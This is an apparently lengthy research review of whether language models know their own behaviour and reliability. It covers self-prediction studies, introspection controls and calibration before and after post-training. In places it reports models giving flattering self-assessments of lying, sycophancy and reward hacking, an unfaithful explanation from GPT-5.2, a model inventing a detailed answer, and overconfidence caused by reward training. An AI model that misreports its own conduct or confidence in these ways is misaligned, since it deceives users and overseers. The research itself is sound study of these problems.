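Post-trained models can predict some of their own behaviour, but in most tests other models predict it about as well. Larger models answer more accurately without showing more knowledge specific to themselves. It is still unclear whether post-training adds such knowledge, because studies of self-prediction rarely compare base models with their post-trained versions.

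### The outsider's guess

Suppose 95 per cent of AI assistants refuse a certain request. A model that predicts it will refuse is probably right, but it could have learned this from text about assistants in general. A correct prediction is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is better than an outsider's:

self-advantage = accuracy of model A about A − accuracy of model B about A

A fair comparison between a model's judgement of itself and another model's judgement of it requires that both have the same information. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) makes this comparison for sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. One model writes a sentence and judges its own temperature, and other models judge that temperature from the same sentence. If they do as well as the first model, it may have judged from the text alone.

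Model B should also resemble A, because two models with different training data would finish a sentence differently. Each would then predict its own ending better than the other's, even without special access to its internal states. For broader tendencies, researchers can ask A about AI assistants in general and check whether that answer describes A as well as its answer about itself does.

The outsider can also be a simple classifier. Singh and colleagues re-examined experiments in which models learned from examples to predict labels calculated from their own activations. In one experiment with three possible labels, Llama 3 70B was right 46 per cent of the time, while a linear classifier that saw only the input embeddings of two words from the prompt was right 50 per cent of the time. The classifier had more examples to learn from, but its success shows that the task doesn't require access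 to the model's later activations.

### Models trained to predict themselves

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known positive result. The researchers asked models to predict features of their responses to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character of the response or whether they would choose the option that brings more wealth, then ran each prompt separately to check. Before any special training, most models did no better than always guessing the most common answer. Those scores partly reflect unwillingness to answer, because the models refused about half of the questions at that stage and the researchers counted refusals as errors.

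Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on about 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. They fine-tuned other models on the same examples and tested all the models on new data sets.

| Model to predict | Predicted by itself | Predicted by the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, so the advantage can't simply reflect one model being better than the other. More data didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35 per cent after 10,000 examples. The older GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 points.

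In a second experiment, the researchers changed the behaviour of the self-trained GPT-4o by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent. The model had not been trained on examples of hypothetical questions answered according to its new behaviour, so it wasn't only repeating what it had learned about itself.

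Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. Asked for the second character of its response to "Near the summits of Mount", a model might first compute "Fuji" and then extract the "u". This would explain why the models failed to predict features of long outputs, such as the name of a story's main character, which they can't compute in one step. Self-simulation would also make the result less remarkable. Singh and colleagues count it as privileged access but not as monitoring of internal states, because a model uses its hidden states in every task. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, the original concept-injection study, interprets the result similarly.

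The advantage was also narrow. When both models were trained to predict whether Llama would change its answer after being asked "Are you sure?", Llama was right 74.5 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 76.5 per cent. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a similar failure with Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Training on claims about a model's behaviour substantially improved predictions, but each model learned as much about the other as about itself.

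Self-prediction training raised GPT-4o's overall score on the Situational Awareness Dataset only from 0.47 to 0.48. A control model with similar training but no self-prediction scored 0.49. The only clear gain was on Predict Tokens, a task similar to the training, where the score rose from 0.26 to 0.41 while the control stayed at 0.26. Even if Predict Tokens made up one of the dataset's seven categories by itself, this gain would add only about 0.02 (0.15/7) to the overall score.

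### Answers and probabilities

In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) objected that Binder and colleagues had not controlled for similarity between models. They tested 21 open models, from 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, without extra training. These included base and post-trained versions of Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1.

For two sentences S₁ and S₂ that differ in grammaticality, the direct measure is the difference in the log probabilities that the model gives them:

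ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

The other measure comes from asking which sentence is better English, with "1" and "2" as the possible answers. The researchers asked twice, with S₁ first and then with S₂ first:

ΔMeta = ½[log P("1" | S₁ first) − log P("2" | S₁ first) + log P("2" | S₂ first) − log P("1" | S₂ first)]

A model that always prefers "1" by the same amount scores zero on ΔMeta, because its bias cancels out. Both measures use only probabilities, so they suit base models.

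If models have privileged access to their own probabilities, A's answers should fit A's probabilities better than those of a very similar model. Song and colleagues correlated the answers of every model with the probabilities of every model and fitted this regression:

r(ΔMeta of A, ΔDirect of B) = b₀ + b₁·r(ΔDirect of A, ΔDirect of B) + effect of the relationship between A and B

The second correlation measures how similar the two models are. They can be the same model, differ in random seed, be base and post-trained versions of one model, belong to the same family, or have none of these relationships. The same-model case is the reference point, so privileged access would make the effects of the other relationships negative.

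None of the effects was significantly negative. On the 294 sentence pairs that produced enough disagreement between models, the effects were about +0.05 both for models of the same family and for unrelated models, whereas privileged access predicts negative effects. The results were similar when the models chose the next word of Wikipedia sentences, recent news, nonsense and random word sequences.

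The strictest comparison used OLMo 2 models that were almost copies of each other, trained on the same data in different orders. The models' advantage in predicting themselves disappeared here. Their answers fitted their own probabilities no better than those of the other models, with differences between −0.011 and +0.008.

The effect for base and post-trained versions of the same model was also close to zero, ranging from +0.002 to +0.026 across six analyses, none significant. A model's answers therefore fitted its other version's probabilities about as well as its own. This doesn't show whether post-training improves self-knowledge, because the category combines base models' answers about post-trained models with post-trained models' answers about base models. Song and colleagues don't report separately how well base and post-trained models' answers fit their own probabilities.

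According to the paper's regression coefficients, doubling the parameter count raises the odds of answering a grammar question correctly by about 19 per cent, but raises the odds of giving the grammatical sentence a higher probability by only 2 per cent. Larger models' answers also tended to match other models' probabilities more closely. The extra parameters seem to have helped the models understand the questions and the language. A separate analysis of models with at least 70 billion parameters found no self-advantage either.

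Song et al. and Binder et al. may both be right, because special training could teach a model to use information it doesn't use by default. The size of the advantage that Binder et al. report is still hard to interpret because their study lacks a similarity control.

### Would the model lie, cave in or cheat?

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested whether models can predict broader tendencies than their next word. It used nine behavioural evaluations, on tendencies such as lying under pressure, misusing tools and giving up a correct answer when a user disagrees. The study covered six small to mid-sized models and three frontier models, with each frontier model tested both with and without reasoning, making 12 entries in total. All were assistants, so the study compares models of different sizes but not base models with post-trained ones.

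Blandfort and Pawar divided each evaluation into conditions, such as academic subjects, and measured how often the model showed the behaviour in each. The model then predicted those rates. A correlation of 1 means that the predicted and measured rates rose and fell exactly in line with each other. If the model predicted the same rate for every condition, they counted the correlation as zero.

| Basis of the prediction | Mean correlation with the model's behaviour |
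|---|---|
| Description of the situation, question about the model itself | +0.04 |
| Description of the situation, question about AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| Exact test items, question about the model itself | +0.24 |
| Exact test items, question about AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| Exact test items, average of other models' answers about themselves | +0.35 |
| Measured behaviour of other models, no question asked | +0.53 |

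Seeing the test items improved the predictions, but asking about the model itself made no measurable difference. The gap between +0.24 and +0.28 is within the margin of error.

The +0.35 is less damaging than it looks, because averages contain less noise than single answers. If k equally good sets of answers each correlate with behaviour at r and with one another at c, their average correlates with behaviour at:

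r·√(k/(1 + (k − 1)c))

With r = 0.25, k = 11 and c = 0.46, this gives 0.35. Averaging alone could therefore account for the other models' lead. A fairer test compares single models. In that comparison, Blandfort and Pawar found that a model's answers correlated only slightly better with its own behaviour (+0.27) than with other models' behaviour (+0.25).

The models did have individual tendencies to discover. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that about 4 per cent of the reliable variation in scores on factual questions was specific to each model, compared with about 97 per cent on a test of whether an airline agent breaks company policy. On the factual questions, even perfect self-knowledge would add little to general knowledge of how AI models behave. The failure on the airline test is more informative, although the models saw only the opening of a long interaction and had to forecast the rest.

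Giving models their own records didn't reveal any special access either. When a model was given its measured rates on other conditions as examples, its predictions correlated with its behaviour at +0.19. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst, reached +0.28 with the same record. In a separate check, the six smaller models predicted about equally well from their own records and from one another's.

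Blandfort and Pawar also found slight evidence of self-simulation. When they asked models to predict a named model's results on factual questions, the predictions matched the predicting model's own behaviour (+0.28) better than the named model's (+0.21). The models apparently worked through the questions themselves, whichever model they were asked about. This gives them some information about their own performance, but they don't seem to recognise that it is about themselves.

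### Flattering answers

Models predicted more favourable rates when asked about "you" than when asked about AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate means bad behaviour, the predicted rates were 15 percentage points lower. On factual questions, where a high rate is good, they were 7 points higher.

The 15 points are the gap between the two predictions, not the error in either. Averaged equally across the six evaluations, self-reports were about 22 points below the measured rates and general reports about 7 points below. Reward hacking, where a model picks an answer it believes is wrong because that answer scores higher, was an exception. For reward hacking, self-reports were only 2 points too low, while general reports were 31 points too high.

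Post-training is a plausible source of this bias, since developers reward assistants for rejecting harmful behaviour. Testing that would require asking base models the same questions. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) makes a related comparison with OLMo 2 1B, measuring the probability of statements beginning "As an AI language model, I don't have". The base model could produce such denials for a chatbot character in a story, but didn't produce them by default. Instruction tuning taught it the denials, and DPO made it apply them more widely. A one-sentence instruction could still reverse them, which suggests they are a learned way of speaking. The experiment doesn't test whether the denials predict behaviour.

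### Does size help?

On four evaluations that all the models could complete, the correlation between self-reports and behaviour was only 0.02 higher for frontier models than for smaller models. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.12 to +0.17, so the data are compatible with either a fairly large advantage for frontier models or a disadvantage. Blandfort and Pawar had planned to show that any advantage was below 0.05, but they acknowledge that the result is too imprecise to show this.

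Across the 12 entries, the correlation between self-report and accuracy on MMLU questions was +0.48, which was not significant (p ≈ 0.12), and three of the models appear twice in the calculation. A larger sample could reveal a real trend in self-report. When the models were shown the test items, however, the correlation was only +0.04. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of model size from that of differences in post-training.

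Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found a better result for both self-knowledge and size by studying explanations. A model judged a case, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Other models then predicted its judgement of a similar case, with and without the explanation. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

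gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without)/(1 − accuracy without)

An explanation that raises accuracy from 80 to 84 per cent has a gain of 20 per cent (0.04/0.20). Across 18 models, gains ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. They rose steadily with model size in the six Qwen 3 models and generally rose with size in Gemma 3, but showed no clear trend among proprietary models.

A model's own explanations also helped more than those from other models that gave the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This is the best evidence that models have self-knowledge without special training, though matching models on one answer is a looser control than comparing nearly identical models, as Song and colleagues did. Explanations can also mislead. GPT-5.2 justified letting a car continue towards four men on the principle that it should not take active measures, but when the groups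 were swapped, it chose to swerve into the men.

These explanations concern one decision that the model has just made or is about to make, while Blandfort and Pawar asked about average behaviour over many situations. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, calls the evidence for privileged access mixed. This difference in tasks probably explains part of the disagreement.

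### Training changes the behaviour being predicted

Blandfort and Pawar found the same division when they fine-tuned models to predict themselves. Training on single responses, as Binder and colleagues had done, raised Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on that task from 45.8 to 73.6 per cent. Its predictions of broader behaviour hardly changed, and the correlation for self-report went from +0.18 to +0.19. Three other models also improved greatly on single responses but little or not at all on broader tendencies.

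They propose that a model computes the features of a particular response while processing the prompt, so training only has to teach it to report them. An average rate over many situations doesn't appear in any one computation, so training can at most teach the model to memorise it. They haven't tested this hypothesis inside the models.

Training on average rates worked better for predicting those rates, but it could also change the behaviour being predicted. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models to predict how much their tendency to agree with a statement depended on whether "yes" or "no" meant agreement. All four became better at predicting this difference, with Llama's correlation rising from 0.46 to 0.93. But the training also shifted the difference by an average of 0.27 in Llama, compared with 0.05 in Gemma 4 31B. The training labels described the model before fine-tuning, so a model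 could learn them perfectly and still be wrong about its current behaviour.

Fine-tuning can also make behaviour easier for anyone to predict. On a test of demographic bias, training on rates raised the correlation between Llama's self-reports and its behaviour by 0.22, but it also raised the correlation for predictions based only on other models' behaviour by 0.13. The remaining 0.09 or so could reflect self-knowledge. The gains didn't carry over consistently to other evaluations.

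### The missing paired comparison

Song and colleagues detected no privileged access to string probabilities at any model size they tested, and frontier models were not clearly better at reporting their general tendencies. Only the usefulness of explanations increased with size, and only in some model families. These experiments don't show whether ordinary post-training helps, because none of them measured self-advantage separately in base models and their post-trained versions. Extra self-prediction training did not improve broader self-knowledge.

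Song and colleagues' measures could fill the gap. For a base model B, let B* be a model trained in the same way with a different random seed, and let P and P* be their post-trained versions. The effect of post-training on self-advantage would be:

[r(ΔMeta of P, ΔDirect of P) − r(ΔMeta of P, ΔDirect of P*)] − [r(ΔMeta of B, ΔDirect of B) − r(ΔMeta of B, ΔDirect of B*)]

The second bracket is close to zero for OLMo 2. The first is unknown because the OLMo 2 models in the study were all base models.

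## Does post-training make models worse at knowing what they know?

Post-training usually makes models overconfident. When a base model gives its answers a probability of 70 per cent, it tends to be right about 70 per cent of the time. The post-trained version's accuracy is often much lower than its probabilities imply. Adjusting all of the model's probabilities with a single number often removes more than half of this error.

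### Measuring calibration

Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90 per cent confidence and 70 of them are right. Its confidence is 20 points too high. Expected calibration error (ECE) averages such gaps over the whole range of confidence. Testers sort the answers into bins by confidence, usually ten, and weight each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b/N) · |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

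Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. If the same model also gives 100 answers at 60 per cent confidence and gets 60 right, the second gap is zero and the ECE is 10 points.

A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If it reports 70 per cent confidence in every answer and gets 70 per cent of them right, its ECE is zero, but its confidence doesn't indicate which answers to check. AUROC measures how reliably a model gives right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, and this model scores 0.5, no better than chance. AUROC is arguably the more important measure of self-knowledge, because uniform overconfidence can be corrected afterwards, but no correction can separate right answers from wrong ones if the model is equally confident in both.

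*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes between confidence in token probabilities, confidence that a model states in words or numbers, and confidence shown in behaviour such as hedging or declining to answer. A model can be well calibrated on one of these and badly calibrated on another.

### Are larger base models better calibrated?

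Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic base models with 0.8, 3, 12 and 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, calibration improved with size in almost all cases. The models could also judge their own answers. The researchers sampled an answer, showed it to the model as a proposed answer and measured the probability it assigned to "True". Larger models were generally better at this, and answers that the largest model rated above 50 per cent likely to be true were far more likely to be right than its answers overall.

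The researchers also trained the models to predict from a question alone whether they would answer it correctly. After training on trivia, the 52-billion-parameter model reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions but only 0.606 on a story-completion task. Training on more kinds of task, including story completion, raised the story-completion score to 0.853. Much of what the model had learned about its own knowledge was therefore specific to the subject of the training questions.

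Later work found no improvement in calibration with size when models answered in their own words. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer. They used the share of samples in the largest group as the model's confidence. In more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, nearly all base models that answered without step-by-step reasoning were well calibrated, including those with a billion parameters or fewer.

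The question format may explain the disagreement. The comparison of Norwegian models showed that small models have trouble with lettered options, so some of the improvement Kadavath and colleagues measured could come from learning to handle those options.

### Confidence before and after post-training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the base and post-trained versions of GPT-4 on part of MMLU, an academic exam. The base version's confidence generally matched its accuracy, but post-training significantly reduced this calibration. The two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice exams OpenAI used, so post-training changed the model's confidence far more than its knowledge.

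Post-trained models can still differ greatly in calibration. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that GPT-4 was right 93 per cent of the time when its confidence averaged 96 per cent, whereas GPT-3.5 was right only 55 per cent of the time at similar confidence. The paper suggests that calibration may improve with scale, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-4's size, and the two models probably differ in post-training too.

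More recent matched pairs separate the two effects better. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six pairs on MMLU, running each post-trained model both with its chat template and with the base model's plain prompt. The table shows ECE in percentage points. The error rate is for the post-trained model with its template.

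| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat template | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 | 30.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 | 20.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 | 27.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 | 16.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 | 41.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 | 25.5% |

Post-training raised expected calibration error (ECE) in every pair, by 15.8 points on average. Changes to the weights account for 13.1 of those points and the chat template for the other 2.7. Accuracy also rose in every pair, but the models' confidence rose more.

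Size made no consistent difference among the base models, but post-training added roughly half as much calibration error to the larger model in each family as to the smaller one. The larger models have a lower ECE mainly because they make fewer mistakes, so the difference isn't good evidence that they keep better track of what they know. An overconfident model's ECE can't exceed its error rate, because at worst it is 100 per cent confident in every answer. Gemma 3 4B has reached that limit, and Gemma 3 27B is at 96 per cent of it. The corresponding shares are 89 and 82 per cent for the two Qwen models and 54 and 53 per cent for the two Llama models. Nakkiran and colleagues likewise found little relationship between accuracy and calibration in overconfident models beyond what this limit imposes.

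The paper describes its expected calibration error (ECE) as covering all four options, but values as high as Gemma's make sense only if the ECE was calculated from the model's chosen option alone.

Few comparable figures exist for the newest commercial models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the technical reports and model cards of nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

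### Why post-training causes overconfidence

Pretraining tends to correct miscalibration because its loss penalises it. Suppose that on questions with two possible answers, a base model assigns its top answer a probability of 70 per cent, but that answer is right only 60 per cent of the time. The model's average loss is −(0.6·log 0.7 + 0.4·log 0.3) = 0.696. Lowering the probability to 60 per cent reduces the loss to 0.673. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining usually makes such easy improvements, provided the model can predict, before it starts writing, how its answers will be distributed.

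They tested this condition by training small add-ons to Qwen 2.5 base models to predict that distribution from the question alone. Models that learned this more easily were also better calibrated. Step-by-step reasoning, which makes the final answer hard to anticipate, left base models underconfident on mathematics problems.

Training for reward has no such tendency. Suppose that, on a set of questions, answer A is right 70 per cent of the time and answer B 30 per cent. A calibrated model that samples from its own probabilities chooses A 70 per cent of the time and is right 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 per cent of the time. A model that always chooses A is right 70 per cent of the time. Rewarding correct answers therefore pushes the probability of A towards 100 per cent, which leaves a gap of 30 percentage points between confidence and accuracy.

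Preference training can have a similar effect. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, attribute overconfidence to "preference collapse", in which a model favours the preferred answer more strongly than human judges do. If 70 per cent of judges prefer one answer, the model might choose it almost every time. The researchers propose that the same tendency carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not it is right.

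If the training objective causes the miscalibration, instruction tuning should harm calibration less than preference training does, because it uses the same loss as pretraining. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B and found that the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and instruction-tuned versions were better calibrated. This is only one model family, and a 2023 study by Zhu and colleagues, cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, identifies instruction tuning and synthetic data as primary causes of miscalibration. Both findings could be right, because the pretraining loss encourages calibration on text like the training data, and instruction data with only confident answers would teach a model to always answer confidently.

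Fine-tuning doesn't always make calibration worse. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024), which studied models that answer questions about images, reports that after fine-tuning, calibration improved on more data sets than it worsened on.

Two further causes concern what models say. According to research by Leng and colleagues (2025), reward models often favour confident responses whether or not they are correct, so reinforcement learning can teach an assistant to sound sure. Kalai and colleagues (2025) point out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. A guess with probability p of being right then has an expected score of p, which is always better than declining. If a wrong answer instead cost w points, guessing would pay only when:

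p − w(1 − p) > 0, or p > w/(1 + w)

With a penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer, a model should answer only when it is more than 75 per cent sure. Benchmarks affect training indirectly, because developers choose training recipes that do well on them. A checkable reward that gives credit only for correct answers directly creates the same incentive to guess.

### Stated confidence

Post-training could in principle make a model's token probabilities less calibrated and still teach it to state its confidence accurately. Tian and colleagues (2023) found that post-trained models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their token probabilities. They compared the two measures within post-trained models, so the result doesn't show that post-training improved either one.

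Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared models before and after post-training. They presented each of the four options as an answer and asked for the model's confidence in it. The table gives the mean ECE over the six pairs, in percentage points. The results for the post-trained models are with the chat template.

| How the model expressed confidence | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the word "true" | 9.6 | 28.8 |
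| A percentage | 39.3 | 60.8 |
| A phrase from "very low" to "very high" | 34.0 | 50.1 |

Every pair got worse by all three methods. But the test is unusual because three-quarters of the answers it presents are wrong. A model that replied "90 per cent" every time would have an ECE of 65 points. The high ECEs therefore largely reflect how readily models endorse wrong answers they are shown, whereas a user normally wants to know about the answer the model chose. On this evidence, post-training makes stated confidence less well calibrated, but the size of the effect in ordinary use is uncertain.

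The models were also more confident in an answer when it appeared to be their own. Their confidence was 16 to 27 points higher on average, depending on the method, when an identical answer was in the assistant's turn instead of the user's. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, at 8 to 22 points. Some of the prompts also changed "the answer" to "your answer", so the wording may explain part of the effect. Kadavath and colleagues had suspected something similar in base models, which found their own samples more plausible and judged samples from smaller models more easily.

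Moving the answer to the user's turn reduces this bias without retraining. A model's stated confidence in its own answer therefore depends partly on the role it is playing, not only on what it knows.

### Declining to answer

Post-training clearly makes it easier for a model to say "I don't know". A base model is unlikely to decline a question unless its prompt contains examples of declining. But refusals show self-knowledge only if the model declines questions it would get wrong at a higher rate than questions it would get right. Discrimination here is the first rate minus the second. It is zero for a model that declines at random, so more frequent refusals after post-training are not in themselves evidence of better self-knowledge. None of the matched-pair studies described here measured discrimination.

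*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) gives examples of how unreliable a model's answers about its own knowledge can be. One model correctly named lignite as the brown, fibrous type of coal, but said it didn't know when the same question began by asking whether it knew the answer. On another question, the model said it didn't know when asked directly, but invented a detailed answer when asked whether it knew. Further training made its responses to the two kinds of question agree. Self-knowledge requires this agreement, but a model could also achieve it by declining both versions of a question it can answer.

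### How much can recalibration recover?

The simplest correction, temperature scaling, divides the scores zᵢ that a model gives its options by a constant τ before converting them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

With two options and a temperature of τ = 2.5, a confidence of 98 per cent becomes 83 per cent. The most likely option stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. Kadavath and colleagues found that this one temperature largely fixed the calibration of their RLHF models on three tests. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might harm calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature couldn't fix.

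Later models have generally needed more than temperature scaling to become well calibrated. Xiao and colleagues chose four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters because they were poorly calibrated after RLHF or DPO. Temperature scaling lowered their ECE from between 14 and 20 points to between 6 and 11. Fine-tuning on 3,000 exam questions lowered it further, to between 2 and 7. The temperature result is better evidence that information about which questions the models find hard survived post-training. Temperature scaling adjusts only one number, so it can't add that information, but fine-tuning on questions with known answers could.

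A base model can help correct the confidence of its post-trained version. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, chose the temperature that best matched the post-trained model's confidence to the base model's. They used only questions on which the two models gave the same answer, because when the answers differ, the base model's confidence in its own answer is a poor guide to whether the post-trained model's answer is right. The method cut the ECE of Gemma 3 12B Instruct on MMLU from 23.7 to 8.6 points without using an answer key. Ordinary temperature scaling, which does use one, reached 9.8.

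Ranking right answers above wrong ones is a harder test. *Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sampled 12 answers per question from Llama 2 7B and checked whether the answers were more likely to be wrong when they varied more in meaning.

| Questions | Samples | Base AUROC | Chat AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 12 from one wording | 0.875 | 0.792 |
| TriviaQA | 2 from each of 6 paraphrases | 0.881 | 0.836 |
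| Natural Questions | 12 from one wording | 0.778 | 0.681 |
| Natural Questions | 2 from each of 6 paraphrases | 0.779 | 0.731 |

When each question had only one wording, the chat model was clearly worse than the base model at signalling its mistakes. General overconfidence can't explain this because AUROC depends only on ranking. Paraphrasing the questions closed about half of the gap and hardly changed the base model's scores. The chat model may repeat one answer to a given wording even when a slight change would produce another, in which case asking the same question 12 times would hide its uncertainty. The other half of the gap could be a real loss of information, though the evidence comes from a single pair of small models from 2023.

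These results count against the view that post-training improves self-knowledge across the board, but they don't show that it erases a model's information about its own reliability. Part of what it damages is a suitable overall level of confidence, which a different model can supply. Luo and colleagues also used the base version of Gemma 3 12B, another company's model, to correct GPT-4o's confidence, and cut its ECE on medical questions from 21.2 to 7.0 points. Gemma has no access to GPT-4o's internal states.

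Predicting which questions it will get wrong could depend more on what a model knows about itself, but this ability too may largely reflect how hard the questions are for any model. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of roughly equal ability that had different pretraining data, and found that each was only somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's.
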